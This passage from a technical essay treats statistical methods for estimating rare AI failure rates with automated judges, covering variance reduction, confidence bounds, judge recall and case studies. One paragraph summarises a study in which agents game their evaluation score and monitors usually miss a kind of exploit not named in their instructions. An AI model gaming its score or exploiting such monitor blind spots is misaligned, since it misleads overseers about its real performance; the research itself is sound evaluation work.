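When failures and flags are both rare, the best weight λ* is close to the judge's precision, and the covariance is close to θr. Tuning removes λ* times the covariance from the variance of each human label, so it removes about θr × precision. The human labels start with a variance of about θ. The share removed is then:

ρ² ≈ recall × precision

The exact version, which Iyanda and Arief also give, has two correction factors that approach 1 as θ falls:

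ρ² = r × precision × (1 − a/r)² × (1−θ)/(1−g)

The approximation gives 0.14 for the example judge, compared with the exact 0.13.

If the judge's precision stays above some fixed level as failures become rarer, the savings therefore settle at a constant. But precision can only do that if the false-alarm rate falls in proportion to θ. If the false-alarm rate stays where it is, the flag rate approaches a, and the share of variance removed becomes roughly:

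ρ² ≈ θ(r−a)² / (a(1−a))

The savings go to zero as the failure rate θ does. For the example judge they are about 17θ, so making failures ten times rarer makes the savings about ten times smaller.

The second limit is more likely to apply when an evaluator keeps the same judge while the model improves. False alarms come from acceptable outputs, and removing nine in ten failures hardly changes the number of those outputs. For the example judge to keep its modest factor of 1.15 at θ = 0.1%, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to 0.2%.

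### False alarms and misses

The next table gives the sample efficiency factor for five judges, assuming the best λ and a very large judged set.

| Judge | θ = 10% | θ = 1% | θ = 0.1% | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall 60%, false-alarm rate 2% | 1.73 | 1.15 | 1.02 | 1 |
| Recall 100%, false-alarm rate 2% | 5.90 | 1.49 | 1.05 | 1 |
| Recall 60%, precision 50% | 1.32 | 1.42 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Recall 60%, no false alarms | 2.35 | 2.49 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
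| Recall 20%, no false alarms | 1.23 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The first two rows show how false alarms reduce the savings. Perfect recall helps a great deal when failures are common, but at θ = 0.1% it raises the factor only from 1.02 to 1.05. At that failure rate, the judge with perfect recall raises about 20 false alarms for every real failure it flags, so the best weight is about 0.05.

Misses do a different kind of damage, which the last two rows isolate. Without false alarms, the formula simplifies to:

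ρ² = r(1−θ)/(1−θr)

When every flag is a real failure, the share of human labels saved is never more than the judge's recall, r, in line with the bound from Dorner and colleagues. The judged set then gives the rate of flagged failures almost exactly, but it contains no information about the failures that the judge missed. People still have to find those in the labelled set, and these missed failures account for a share 1−r of the original variance. A judge that catches one failure in five therefore saves at most a fifth of the human labels, however many outputs it grades.

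Recall and precision count equally in the product, but people don't usually choose a judge's threshold that way. Suppose a stricter setting has 60% recall and 60% precision, and a looser one has 80% recall and 30% precision. Someone who wants to catch misbehaviour as it happens may well prefer the looser setting, but the stricter one is better for estimating a rare failure rate because its product is higher (0.36 against 0.24). Iyanda and Arief use this product to choose their one-feature classifier's threshold.

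The same formula shows what would become of the real judges from earlier sections if their error rates carried over to rarer failures:

| Judge | Factor in the original data | θ = 1% | θ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SARSteer* judge | 3.1 (θ = 37.2%) | 1.06 | 1.01 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2.7 (θ = 4.6%) | 1.41 | 1.04 |
| Matching of refusal phrases | 2.0 (θ = 4.6%) | 1.25 | 1.03 |
| HarmBench classifier | 1.8 (θ = 4.6%) | 1.36 | 1.05 |

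The *SARSteer* judge loses the most savings because it flags nearly 14% of acceptable outputs. The HarmBench classifier ranks last when failures are most common and narrowly first when they are rarest. It misses almost half of the failures but has the lowest false-alarm rate. That rate is based on only six false alarms, so the ranking for rare failures is uncertain.

### Evidence from skin cancer and power grids

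The loss also appears in a medical dataset, with no need to assume that error rates carry over. In *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, Chen, Guo and Li (2026) calculate how many expert labels a study needs when it also has machine predictions. One of their cases is a collection of 33,126 skin images, 1.8% of which show melanoma. They trained three predictors and calculated how many confirmed diagnoses a study would need to detect a one-percentage-point difference in prevalence if it had another 10,000 images with only predictions.

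Without predictions, 1,334 labels were needed. The best predictor, based on a general-purpose image model, reduced this to 1,296, a saving of less than 3%. Its AUROC was 0.83, so it gave a melanoma a higher score than a harmless lesion 83% of the time. A predictor using only information such as age and the location of the lesion had an AUROC of 0.72 and needed 1,299 labels. One based on small versions of the images needed more labels, 1,310, although its AUROC was higher, at 0.79. Despite their AUROCs, all three predictors had a ρ² below 0.05.

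AUROC is a poor guide to the savings because it compares one positive with one negative, so it does not account for how many more negatives there are. For a yes-or-no judge it equals (1 + r − a)/2, which does not contain θ. The example judge's AUROC would stay at 0.79 as failures became rarer, while its efficiency factor fell from 1.73 to 1.02. By contrast, when Chen, Guo and Li estimated the balance between two almost equally common cell types, a good predictor had a ρ² of 0.98 and reduced the planned number of labelled cells from 785 to 306.

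Iyanda and Arief kept the savings even at very low failure rates. In their simulations, across outage probabilities from one in a thousand to one in a million, a classifier built from decision trees removed 60–64% of the variance, cutting it by a factor of 2.5 to 2.8. Even a rule based only on temperature removed about a quarter.

They achieved this by drawing most of the training days from hot weather and high load forecasts, the conditions in which the outages occurred. They also had the classifier predict the size of the load, so that they could move its threshold as the outage became rarer. The same kind of classifier trained on 10,000 ordinary days removed 34% of the variance at an outage rate of one in a thousand, 5% at one in ten thousand, and none at lower rates.

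Iyanda and Arief prove that if the load and the predictor follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation below 1, the savings vanish as the outage becomes rarer, even with the best threshold at every level. This happens because the predictor agrees with the load on moderately bad days but less on extreme ones. At a correlation of 0.98, the share of variance removed would still fall from 54% to 38% over their range.

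A judge of language models may not be able to match their success. In the grid simulation, rarer outages are more extreme, and the inputs remain informative about extremes. When a developer makes a language model safer, the blatant failures may well disappear first, leaving the ones that are hard to recognise. The judge's recall would then fall along with the failure rate.

The classifier's inputs also limit how much variance any classifier can remove. Doubling the noise that Iyanda and Arief's inputs did not capture lowered this limit from 64% to 38%. A judge that reads only the conversation has the same problem. It needs the log of the model's tool use to check whether the model ran the search it described, and a more capable judge without the log may do little better.

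All of this assumes that people label a random sample. Waldetoft, Torgander and Magnusson (2025), in *Prediction-powered estimators for finite population statistics in highly imbalanced textual data*, instead used a classifier's scores to help choose which Swedish police reports people would read. In a simulation where about 0.5% of reports concerned the crime they were counting, this cut the standard error of the count from 600 to 102 with 500 labels (explained in a later section).

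### The price of estimating the weight

The factors above assume that the evaluator knows λ*. The general analysis of that assumption came earlier, but rare failures allow a much simpler version of it. In the formula that Mani and colleagues derived for cross-fitted tuning, the judge helps only if the gain exceeds the loss from misestimating the covariance plus the cross term between the two halves. With rare failures, rare flags, a false-alarm rate well below the recall and a very large judged set, these come to approximately:

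- Gain: θ²r²/(ng), because the covariance is about θr and the variance of J is about g.
- Loss: 2θr/(n²g). Each half has n/2 labels, and the estimated covariance is essentially the share of them that are flagged failures, which has variance θr/(n/2).
- Cross term: 2θ²r²/(n²g²), because λ* is about θr/g.

Multiplying each by n²g/(θr) leaves nθr for the gain, 2 for the loss and 2θr/g for the cross term. Since θr/g is the precision, cross-fitted tuning beats human labels alone only if:

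nθr > 2(1 + precision)

The left side is the expected number of labelled failures that the judge also flagged. This number must exceed two for a judge with very low precision and four for a judge with no false alarms. If the evaluator expects only one or two such failures, ignoring the judge gives an estimate with lower variance.

For the example judge at θ = 1%, the rule gives 411 human labels, almost the same as the earlier exact figure. The table below uses the exact formula.

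| Judge | θ | Human labels needed to break even | Factor with unlimited labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall 60%, false-alarm rate 2% | 10% | 50 | 1.73 |
| Recall 60%, false-alarm rate 2% | 1% | 410 | 1.15 |
| Recall 60%, false-alarm rate 2% | 0.1% | 3,500 | 1.02 |
| Recall 60%, no false alarms | 1% | 650 | 2.49 |
| Recall 20%, no false alarms | 1% | 2,000 | 1.25 |

In the third row, using the judge makes the estimate worse until an evaluator has labeled about 3,500 outputs, and after that it improves the estimate by at most 2%.

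In the fourth row, a judge with no false alarms needs more labels to break even than the example judge does, because estimating the weight involves dividing by Var(J), which is only 0.006 for this judge. With 100 labels, a half that contains one flagged failure gives an estimated weight of about 3.4, when the right value is 1. The overall variance is then about 4.3 times that of human labels alone.

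Dividing instead by the variance of J within the same half would keep the estimated weight between −1 and 1, although a half with no flags gives no estimate. The other option is to fix the weight in advance, which requires a reasonable guess at its value.

That guess requires some knowledge of recall, which has to be estimated from the same few failures. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* gives an example from medical records. If 2% of patients have a disease, a random sample of 500 contains about ten of them. An algorithm that finds nine of the ten has an estimated recall of 90%, but the 95% interval runs from about 60% to nearly 100%. For a judge with no false alarms, the savings factor would be 2.5 at 60% recall and about 50 at 98%. An evaluator can't determine from a pilot study of that size which to expect.

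Iyanda and Arief encountered the small-sample problem in their simulations, where they estimated the weight without splitting the data. They report that with only about two observed outages, the classifier could increase the variance, and the intervals contained the true value too rarely. Coverage was close to 95% from about twenty outages onward, and they advise planners not to commit to a decision with fewer than that. Observing twenty failures requires about 2,000 human labels on randomly sampled outputs when θ = 1%, and about 20,000 when θ = 0.1%.

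### Absolute and relative precision

An evaluator can state the margin of error in percentage points or as a fraction of the failure rate θ. As failures become rarer, the first shrinks and the second grows. With 1,000 human labels and no judge, the standard error falls from 0.95 percentage points at θ = 10% to 0.10 at θ = 0.1%, but it rises from 9% of θ to 100%.

The next table shows how many human labels each kind of 95% margin requires, first without a judge and then with the example judge at its best weight and a very large judged set.

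| θ | ±0.1 points, no judge | ±0.1 points, with judge | ±10% of θ, no judge | ±10% of θ, with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 346,000 | 200,000 | 3,460 | 2,000 |
| 1% | 38,000 | 33,000 | 38,000 | 33,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,840 | 3,770 | 384,000 | 377,000 |

The judge saves the same proportion of labels under either target, because it multiplies both requirements by 1 − ρ². With a fixed margin in percentage points, few human labels are needed when failures are rare, so losing the judge's help hardly matters. With a fixed relative margin, the number of human labels needed grows roughly as 400/θ, a rule of thumb from Iyanda and Arief, and the judge saves the smallest proportion when the most labels are needed. It still saves nearly 7,000 labels in the last row, more than at θ = 1%, so running it could be worthwhile for someone able to collect the other 377,000.

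Safety claims usually need relative precision, meaning a margin of error that is small compared with the failure rate. If a model fails in 0.1% of conversations, a margin of ±0.1 percentage points allows anything from no failures to twice the true rate, or between 0 and 20,000 failures in ten million conversations. Such an estimate could not support a claim that the rate is below 0.15%, or that a new version has halved it. Chen, Guo and Li's melanoma study needed about 1,300 labels even though its target precision of one percentage point was easier to reach, at more than half of the 1.8% prevalence.

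The exception is when the limit is far above the true rate. To show that this model fails less than 1% of the time, the evaluator doesn't need to know whether the rate is 0.1% or 0.2%. By the rule of three, about 300 human labels are often enough without a judge. But developers tend to set lower limits for more serious failures, and a model can pass a 0.1% limit only if the margin of error is below 0.1 percentage points.

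## Confidence bounds when the labelled set holds few or no failures

If a model fails 0.1% of the time, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 random outputs contain no failures. The evaluator then has to report an upper bound on the failure rate. The exact binomial bound from the human labels alone is 0.30%, and adding an automated judge often makes the bound worse.

Most of this section uses the same sample. The example judge (60% recall, 2% false-alarm rate) grades a model with θ = 0.1% and flags 2,060 of the 100,000 outputs in the judged set. People label another 1,000 outputs and find no failures, but the judge wrongly flags 20 of them.

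### How the normal approximation fails

Every human label in this sample is 0, so the sample variance of Y is zero, and so is its covariance with J. Power tuning then estimates λ as zero, so the judge's 2,060 flags have no effect and the interval is 0% ± 0. The bootstrap doesn't help, because every resample of the thousand labels is also all zeros.

Methods that need the judge's recall cannot be used when the labelled set holds no failures. Feng and colleagues estimate recall as the number of flagged failures divided by the number of failures, which is then 0/0. Their main illustration uses a limit of 25% and 100 human labels, where a labelled set almost never has no failures.

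The plain method gives a poor interval. The estimate is 2.06% − 2.00% = 0.06%, and the interval runs from −0.81% to 0.93%. One more false alarm would have made the estimate itself negative, which happens in about 40% of samples from this model. Raising negative values to zero doesn't change the upper end, which is three times the exact bound.

A better judge can make the plain interval less trustworthy. If a judge has the same 60% recall but no false alarms, the failures it misses make up 0.04% of outputs, so a set of 1,000 human labels has a 67% chance of containing none of its mistakes. When that happens, the estimated rectifier and its variance are both zero, and the interval is about 0.060% ± 0.015 percentage points, which excludes the true rate of 0.1%. The table gives the coverage of several 95% intervals, calculated from the binomial distribution for 1,000 human labels and, for intervals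 that use a judge, 100,000 judge labels.

| Interval | θ = 1% | θ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone, normal approximation | 93% | 63% |
| Plain method, judge with 60% recall and no false alarms | 90% | 33% |
| Human labels alone, Wilson | 96% | 92% |
| Human labels alone, exact binomial | 98% | 98% |

In the first two rows, nearly all the errors are in the dangerous direction, with the whole interval below the true rate. The Wilson interval includes every rate under which the observed count would be unsurprising. It calculates the variance from each candidate rate instead of from the sample, so it doesn't shrink to a single point when the count is zero.

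In simulations, Arawjo also found that bootstrap-based comparisons were often miscalibrated in small samples, and warns against bootstrap intervals for evaluations with fewer than 100 results. Arawjo's software does not report results from fewer than 15 human labels. That minimum is low for rare failures, since 15 labels without a failure only show that θ is below 18%. Iyanda and Arief's minimum of about twenty observed events is safer.

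### Two bounds that share one error probability

Angelopoulos and colleagues also gave a version of their method that does not use the normal approximation. To get a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, an evaluator divides the permitted 5% error probability between two simpler bounds:

1. Find an upper bound on the judge's flag rate from the judged set, with an error probability of, say, 0.5%.
2. Find a lower bound on the rectifier from the labelled set, with an error probability of 4.5%.
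3. Subtract the second from the first.

If both bounds hold, θ is below the result. By the union bound, the probability that at least one fails is at most 0.5% + 4.5% = 5%, for any judge and any sample size.

The first step adds little uncertainty because the judged set is large. In the sample, the exact binomial bound on the flag rate is 2.18%, compared with the observed 2.06%. The quality of the result depends almost entirely on the second step.

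Hoeffding's inequality is the best-known tool for that step. It gives the average of n values a margin of

width × √( log(1/δ) / (2n) )

where width is the size of the range the values can take and δ is the error probability. J − Y can be anything from −1 to 1, so the width is 2. With 1,000 labels the margin is 7.7 percentage points at δ = 5% and 7.9 at 4.5%. The final bound is 2.18% − 2.00% + 7.88%, or about 8.1%, which is useless when the human labels alone give 0.30%.

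The formula does not depend on how often J and Y differ, so a judge that is nearly always right gets the same margin as one that guesses. Reducing the margin to 0.1 percentage points would take about six million human labels.

Empirical-Bernstein bounds take account of the sample variance, V. A common version has the margin

√( 2V log(2/δ) / n ) + 7 × width × log(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

The first term is small when the judge makes few mistakes. The second allows for rare, large values that the sample may have missed, and it remains even when V is zero. In the sample the two terms are 1.2 and 1.8 percentage points, and the final bound is about 3.2%.

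### Bounds from betting

Angelopoulos and colleagues default to a tighter confidence interval, a betting interval developed by Ian Waudby-Smith and Aaditya Ramdas. The method is easiest to understand when applied to human labels alone.

Suppose we want to reject the claim that the failure rate is at least θ₀. A gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the claim on each output. After each human label, the wealth is multiplied by

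1 + ν(θ₀ − Y)

where ν, between 0 and 1, is the size of the bet. The gambler gains a little from every acceptable output and loses a lot from every failure. If the claim is true, these bets make no profit on average, so the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Once it does reach 20, we can reject the claim at the 5% level. The upper bound on θ is the smallest θ₀ that we can reject.

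With the largest bet, ν = 1, and no failures, the wealth after n labels is (1 + θ₀)ⁿ. This equals 20 when θ₀ is about 3/n, so 1,000 labels give a bound of 0.30%, almost the same as the binomial bound. But a failure multiplies the wealth by θ₀, and one failure early in the sample raises the bound to about 0.8%, compared with an exact bound of 0.47%. Halving the bet reduces that loss but doubles the bound after no failures to 0.6%. Practical versions therefore set each bet from the variance seen so far. With no failures in 1,000 labels, the usual rule gives a bound of about 0.31%.

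In return for this slight loss, the evaluator can stop at any time. The exact binomial bound assumes a sample size chosen in advance. Suppose a model fails exactly 1% of the time, and an evaluator recomputes the 95% bound after every label and stops as soon as the bound falls below 1%. The model would pass within 1,000 labels about 12% of the time, not 5%. A betting bound's error probability stays at 5% however often the evaluator checks, a property called anytime validity.

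### Adding the judge to a bet

The gambler's wealth is an example of an e-value, a non-negative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 if the claim being tested is true. Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025), in *Prediction-Powered E-Values*, bring the judge into such bets. Outputs arrive one at a time, the judge labels each one, and a person also labels it with probability π. Write e(Y) for the factor by which a label Y would multiply the wealth. The method uses:

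- e(J) if only the judge labels the output
- e(J) + [e(Y) − e(J)]/π if a person labels it too

The two cases average to e(Y) over the random choice of whether a person labels the output, so the error guarantee holds however bad the judge is. The evaluator can also retrain the judge or change π during the evaluation, as long as each decision uses only past data. Ordinary prediction-powered inference requires a judge fixed in advance or a separate data split.

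The drawback is that dividing by π can make the wealth negative unless the bets are small. To prevent this, the smallest possible factor has to be at least 1 − π times the largest. If people label 1% of outputs, no single label can change the factor by more than about 1%.

In a study of diabetes prevalence, Csillag and colleagues capped the bets with a formula that leaves room to bet in either direction. At a failure-rate threshold of θ₀ = 1%, that formula would allow only minute bets, so certifying a model would take about 29,000 human labels even if neither the judge nor any person found a failure. A cap derived only for bets that failures are rarer than θ₀ would reduce this to about 300, the same as the rule of three. The high label count therefore comes from the choice of cap rather than from e-values themselves, but anyone who reuses the formula for rare failures will face it.

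In their first case study, they knew the diabetes status of 1% of people, and their interval was narrower than those from these labels alone and from plain prediction-powered inference. In their second, they monitored a classifier of forest types with labels for 0.5% of the data, and detected a rising error rate much sooner than they could with those labels alone. But diabetes is common, and the alarm level in the second study was above 5%. *Extending Prediction-Powered Inference through Conformal Prediction* (2025) replaces the single prediction in this construction with a set of plausible labels, and reports results comparable to those of existing methods on the prevalence of phishing attacks.

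### Semi-supervised risk control

*Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Einbinder, Ringel and Romano, 2024) gives two finite-sample bounds for a fixed labelled set. The paper uses these bounds to adjust a setting of a machine-learning system until its error rate is provably below a given limit, but they apply equally to a model's failure rate.

The first avoids splitting the error probability. It assigns each labelled output its own block of N/n outputs from the judged set and computes

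W = (average J in the block) + Y − J

The average of the n values of W equals the plain prediction-powered estimate. The values are independent, so a single betting bound on their mean is enough.

W can range from −1 to 2, so the published method limits bets to 1/3, one over the width of that range. Even if the judge is right about every output, the margin is therefore about 9/n, three times the margin from the rule of three. In the sample, which also has 20 false alarms, the bound is roughly 1.2%. With unlimited judge labels, a perfect judge improves on the exact bound from human labels only once people have found about 20 failures. That takes about 2,000 human labels at θ = 1% and 20,000 at θ = 0.1%.

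Their second bound is specific to yes-or-no labels and uses exact binomial bounds. It starts from

θ ≤ g + θ(1−r)

The failure rate is at most the flag rate plus the rate of missed failures. The evaluator bounds the flag rate from the judged set and the rate of missed failures from the labelled set, then adds the two bounds. The evaluator allocates most of the error probability to the bound on missed failures, because the labelled set is smaller.

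This inequality counts every flag as a failure, including false alarms. In the sample, the bound is 2.18% + 0.31%, or about 2.5%. More human labels would reduce only the second term, so the example judge's bound cannot fall below its flag rate of about 2%. The inequality is exact for a judge that raises no false alarms.

Einbinder and colleagues tested both bounds on ImageNet photographs. A classifier gave a set of possible labels for each photo, and the failure rate was the share of sets that left out the correct label. They wanted this rate to be at most 15%, with 90% confidence. With 130 human labels and a bound based on the normal approximation, the rate exceeded 15% in 18% of trials, more than the 10% allowed. The finite-sample versions were valid throughout. The yes-or-no bound did best with few labels, and the betting bound overtook it as the number grew. The yes-or-no bound had an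 advantage in this experiment because the predicted labels could not cause false alarms.

In a second experiment, a language model classified film reviews and could stop reading early if that lowered accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. With 300 human labels, the betting version was so conservative that the model never stopped early. With 4,000 labels, the betting version did better than human labels alone, and the yes-or-no version lost its advantage.

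Neither experiment involved a rare failure. At a 15% failure rate, even 130 labels contain about 20 failures, so the results provide little evidence about a limit of 1% or 0.1%.

Both bounds use the judge at full weight. Einbinder and colleagues point out that an evaluator can't tune the weight λ on the same labels and keep a finite-sample guarantee. Setting aside 200 of their 2,000 labels for tuning helped when the predictions were inaccurate and hurt slightly when they were good. For rare failures, full weight is usually far too much. The example judge's best weight at θ = 0.1% is about 0.03. An evaluator who fixed that weight before seeing the labels could use it in the betting bound, which would give just over 0.3% for the sample. This avoids most of the harm from full weight but is still no better than ignoring the judge.

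### Separate exact bounds for flagged and unflagged outputs

The yes-or-no bound is too high because it treats all flags as failures. An evaluator can instead use the labelled set to bound the failure rate among flagged outputs (the judge's precision) and among unflagged ones:

θ = g × (failure rate among flagged) + (1 − g) × (failure rate among unflagged)

Exact binomial bounds are valid for both groups. The number of labelled outputs in each group is random, but given that number, the number of failures among them follows a binomial distribution. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) proves the corresponding result for outputs that an automated judge selects by a fixed rule. The three bounds, including the one for g, again share a total error probability of 5%.

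For the sample, with 0.5% for the flag rate and 2.25% for each group:

1. The flag rate is at most 2.18%.
2. People labelled 20 flagged outputs and found no failures, so at most 17.3% of flagged outputs are failures.
3. People labelled 980 unflagged outputs and found no failures, so at most 0.39% of unflagged outputs are failures.
4. The overall bound is 2.18% × 17.3% + 97.82% × 0.39%, or about 0.75%.

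This bound is much lower than 2.5%, but still two and a half times the bound we get by ignoring the judge. Each group contributes about 0.38 percentage points, even though one is nearly fifty times larger than the other, because the small group also has few labels. Splitting a random sample into two groups that contain no failures therefore roughly doubles the bound, and the lower error probability for each group raises it a little further.

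The next table compares these methods on that sample and on one graded by a much better judge. In the second case, people find ten failures in 1,000 outputs, the judge's labels all match theirs, and the judge flags 1,000 of the 100,000 outputs in the judged set.

| 95% upper bound on θ | No failures, 20 false alarms | Ten failures, judge always right |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone, exact binomial | 0.30% | 1.7% |
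| Two bounds, Hoeffding for the rectifier | 8.1% | 9.0% |
| Two bounds, empirical Bernstein for the rectifier | 3.2% | 2.9% |
| Einbinder and colleagues, betting | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| Einbinder and colleagues, yes-or-no version | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| Separate exact bounds by group | 0.75% | 1.5% |

Only the two methods that use exact bounds and keep the labels as yes-or-no values improve on the bound from the human labels alone. They do so only with the second judge, where they reduce the bound from 1.7% to about 1.4%. The judged set shows almost exactly how many outputs the judge flags, but 1,000 human labels can't rule out missed failures in another 0.3% of outputs.

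An evaluator has to choose one of these bounds before seeing the labels. Calculating all six and reporting the lowest would raise the error probability above 5%.

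## Failures the judge never flags

Judge labels carry no information about the failures a judge misses, so the number of human labels limits how low an upper bound on the failure rate can go, no matter how many outputs the judge grades. An evaluator can get below this limit by assuming the judge has some minimum recall, but that assumption is hard to check.

### Two worlds with the same judge labels

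The judge's labels can have the same distribution in two different worlds, however many outputs it grades. In the clean world, the model never fails, and the judge wrongly flags 2% of its outputs. In the flawed world, the judge still wrongly flags 2% of outputs, but a share ε of all outputs are failures, and the judge passes all of them.

The evaluator can distinguish the flawed world from the clean one only if a person labels one of the failures. In the flawed world, the chance that people find no failure in n random outputs is (1−ε)ⁿ. If they find none, the evaluator's data look just as they would in the clean world.

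Take n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1%. People find no failures 37% of the time. A method that reported a bound below 0.1% whenever people found nothing would therefore be wrong 37% of the time in the flawed world, and a 95% bound may be wrong only 5% of the time. The same reasoning works for any ε. In the clean world, a valid method can report a bound below ε with a probability of at most about

0.05 / (1−ε)ⁿ

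With 1,000 labels, that limit is 14% for a bound below 0.1% and 37% for a bound below 0.2%. It reaches 100% only at 0.3%, the value given by the rule of three. A valid method can report a smaller bound by chance. For example, a method would be valid if it ignored the data and reported 0% at random one time in twenty and 100% otherwise. But without assumptions, no method can reliably report a bound below about 3/n.

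The exact binomial bound from human labels alone already reaches this floor, so none of the methods in the previous section beat 0.30% on the sample with no failures. Using a judge that gives scores or written explanations does not lower the floor, since the hidden failures could receive the same scores and explanations as acceptable outputs.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) proves a related result for two models that check the same claims without human labels. Each claim is paired with its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, so counting these contradictions gives a lower bound on shared error. If both models accept only the false claim, their verdicts look the same as correct agreement. Unlabelled verdicts can therefore prove that shared errors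 exist, but they can't show that even one agreed answer is right. On three datasets, 8–37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, and the contradictions could confirm only 2–11%.

### Assuming a minimum recall

Suppose the evaluator assumes that the judge catches at least a share r_min of failures. The rate of flagged failures is θr, so

θ ≤ (rate of flagged failures) / r_min

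The failure rate θ equals the rate of flagged failures, which people can measure by checking the flagged outputs, divided by the judge's recall. If the judge flags nothing in 100,000 outputs, the rate of flagged failures is below 0.003% by the rule of three. Assuming recall is at least 60%, θ is below 0.005%. Getting the same bound from human labels alone would require labeling 60,000 outputs and finding no failures.

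The assumption does this by ruling out the flawed world, where the judge's recall is zero. If the assumption is wrong, the bound is wrong too. The next table shows what the true failure rate would be if people had confirmed that flagged failures make up 0.06% of outputs.

| True recall | True failure rate |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.07% |
| 60% | 0.10% |
| 40% | 0.15% |
| 20% | 0.30% |
| 5% | 1.2% |

An evaluator who assumes a recall of 60% reports 0.1% in every row. If the true recall is 20%, the model fails three times as often as reported. Grading more outputs would only make the 0.06% estimate more precise.

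Unlike in the constrained method of Shen and colleagues, a wrong value for the judge's recall matters more here than a wrong value for its false-alarm rate, because people have already checked the flags and removed the false alarms.

A random labelled set provides a weak check on recall. If people find no failures in 1,000 outputs, θ is below 0.30%, so with flagged failures at 0.06% the recall must be at least 20%. To show that recall is at least 60%, the evaluator would have to show that θ is at most 0.1%, which is the conclusion the recall assumption was meant to support. Testing the assumption by random sampling therefore takes at least as many labels as testing the conclusion directly, so an evaluator who wants to use fewer labels has to find failures some other way.

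### Planted failures and failures found earlier

One way to estimate the judge's recall is to write failures on purpose, mix them with ordinary outputs and count how many the judge flags. If it flags 60 of 100 planted failures, the 95% lower bound on its recall for failures of that sort is about 51%. Planting failures takes much less work than finding natural ones, since collecting 100 natural failures at a failure rate of θ = 0.1% would mean reading about 100,000 outputs.

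Planted failures measure the judge's recall only on the kinds of failure that were planted. Overall recall is an average over all kinds, weighted by how often each occurs. Suppose the judge catches 60% of failures of the planted kinds, but these kinds make up only a third of the model's real failures and the judge catches none of the others. Its overall recall is then 20%, and planting ten thousand more failures of the same kinds would only make the 60% estimate more precise.

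In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) survey tests of systems that detect hallucinations (unsupported or false statements by language models). They separate errors that models make naturally from errors that researchers provoke or construct, and argue that a detector's score depends on the test as well as the detector. A detector with 60% recall on constructed errors may therefore have a different recall on natural ones.

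*HalluPeer* (2026) planted errors on a large scale, using a language model to insert factual errors of 205 detailed types into human-written peer reviews of machine-learning papers. Given whole reviews from one conference, Llama-3.3-70B caught 23% of those with a planted error, while GPT-OSS-120B caught 87%. However, the reported precision and accuracy imply that GPT-OSS-120B also flagged about three-quarters of the clean reviews, which makes its 87% less impressive. Llama's recall rose to 64% when it judged single sentences, so even planted errors do not give a single recall figure to apply elsewhere.

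Judges trained on these planted errors did much better, and did almost as well on errors inserted by a different language model. This suggests that the judges did not depend heavily on how one model words its errors. But both sets of errors came from the same taxonomy, so the result doesn't show how well the judges detect other kinds. The paper acknowledges that natural errors may involve more complex failures of reasoning, which are hard to imitate by editing a sentence.

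The most direct evidence on unknown kinds of failure comes from *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026), which tests whether monitors can tell an agent that games its score from one that honestly fails. A capable monitor met the success criterion set in advance. But when the agent used a kind of exploit not covered in the monitor's instructions, the monitor usually described the action correctly and then did not count it as manipulation. This happened even when the instructions defined manipulation by its effect on the score, and a replication found the same result. A smaller monitor reliably flagged the new exploit, but the reasons it gave were false, so there is little reason to expect it to catch other new exploits. These results come from one test environment with small agents.

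Recall also varies among familiar kinds of failure. In *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026), judges were more reliable on errors that were explicit and easy to verify from the text. Planted errors probably also tend to be explicit and easy to verify, since someone had to specify them.

Failures found earlier have the advantage of coming from a real model, but they include only those that somebody or something caught. For example, another judge's recall on the 1,437 harmful outputs in *A Coin Flip for Safety* would probably overstate its recall on harmful outputs in general, because the collection leaves out everything that its first judge, StrongREJECT, missed. Another problem arises if the developer fixes the failures it finds, because the next model's failures will then come disproportionately from kinds that nobody found.

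An evaluator can reduce these problems by planting many kinds of failure, leaving some of them out of the judge's instructions, and setting r_min to the lowest recall among the kinds instead of the average. I would trust the resulting bound more than one based on the average, though it still assumes that no unplanted kind is much harder to catch than the hardest planted one.

### A production agent whose judge reported no defects

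*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared automated checks with human review on a commercial agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand in English and Mandarin. The agent searches the menu, edits a cart, handles dietary needs and is supposed to place an order only after the customer confirms it. A program generated the test conversations from 34 kinds of scenario, and most conversations had five to nine user turns.

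A language-model judge gave each conversation a separate pass or fail for understanding the customer's intent, keeping to the brand's voice, and personalisation. It could also note suspected bugs. A separate "gate" produced the verdict that could block a release. The ground truth came from an analyst who read the full conversations and the agent's tool calls, and recorded a problem as a pattern only if it recurred. In the third batch, each kind of scenario had its own reviewer, and a verifier then tried to refute every finding.

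| Batch | Confirmed by human review | Caught automatically |
|---|---|---|
| First | 9 recurring patterns | 2, or 22% (95% interval 6% to 55%) |
| Second, 100 conversations | 23 distinct defects | 0 (95% interval 0% to 14%) |
| Third | 85 of 147 suspected issues | No figure given |

Pooling the patterns across batches gives a recall of about 18%, which Zhang and colleagues treat as a rough guide because the counts measure different things in different batches.

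The judge flagged nothing in the second batch, so the Rogan–Gladen estimate would be zero or negative whatever the judge's recall, because its numerator is the flag rate minus the false-alarm rate. Prediction-powered inference would have returned the human estimate, but it would not have reduced the number of human labels needed. When a gate does report some failures, low recall implies a large correction. For example, if recall were 20% and there were no false alarms, a reported rate of 10% would mean a true rate of 50%. Zhang and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, since they measured recall on patterns, not conversations, and did not measure false alarms.

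The zero is weaker evidence about language models than the paper's title suggests. The gate fails a conversation only if the agent crashes, gives no answer or breaks a hard-coded check, and it does not use the judge's scores. In one set of 220 conversations, the gate passed all of them, although the judge wrote bug notes on 125. Of those notes, 114 described problems with the cart or with order confirmation. The judge had no category for such problems and marked 113 of them as brand-voice faults.

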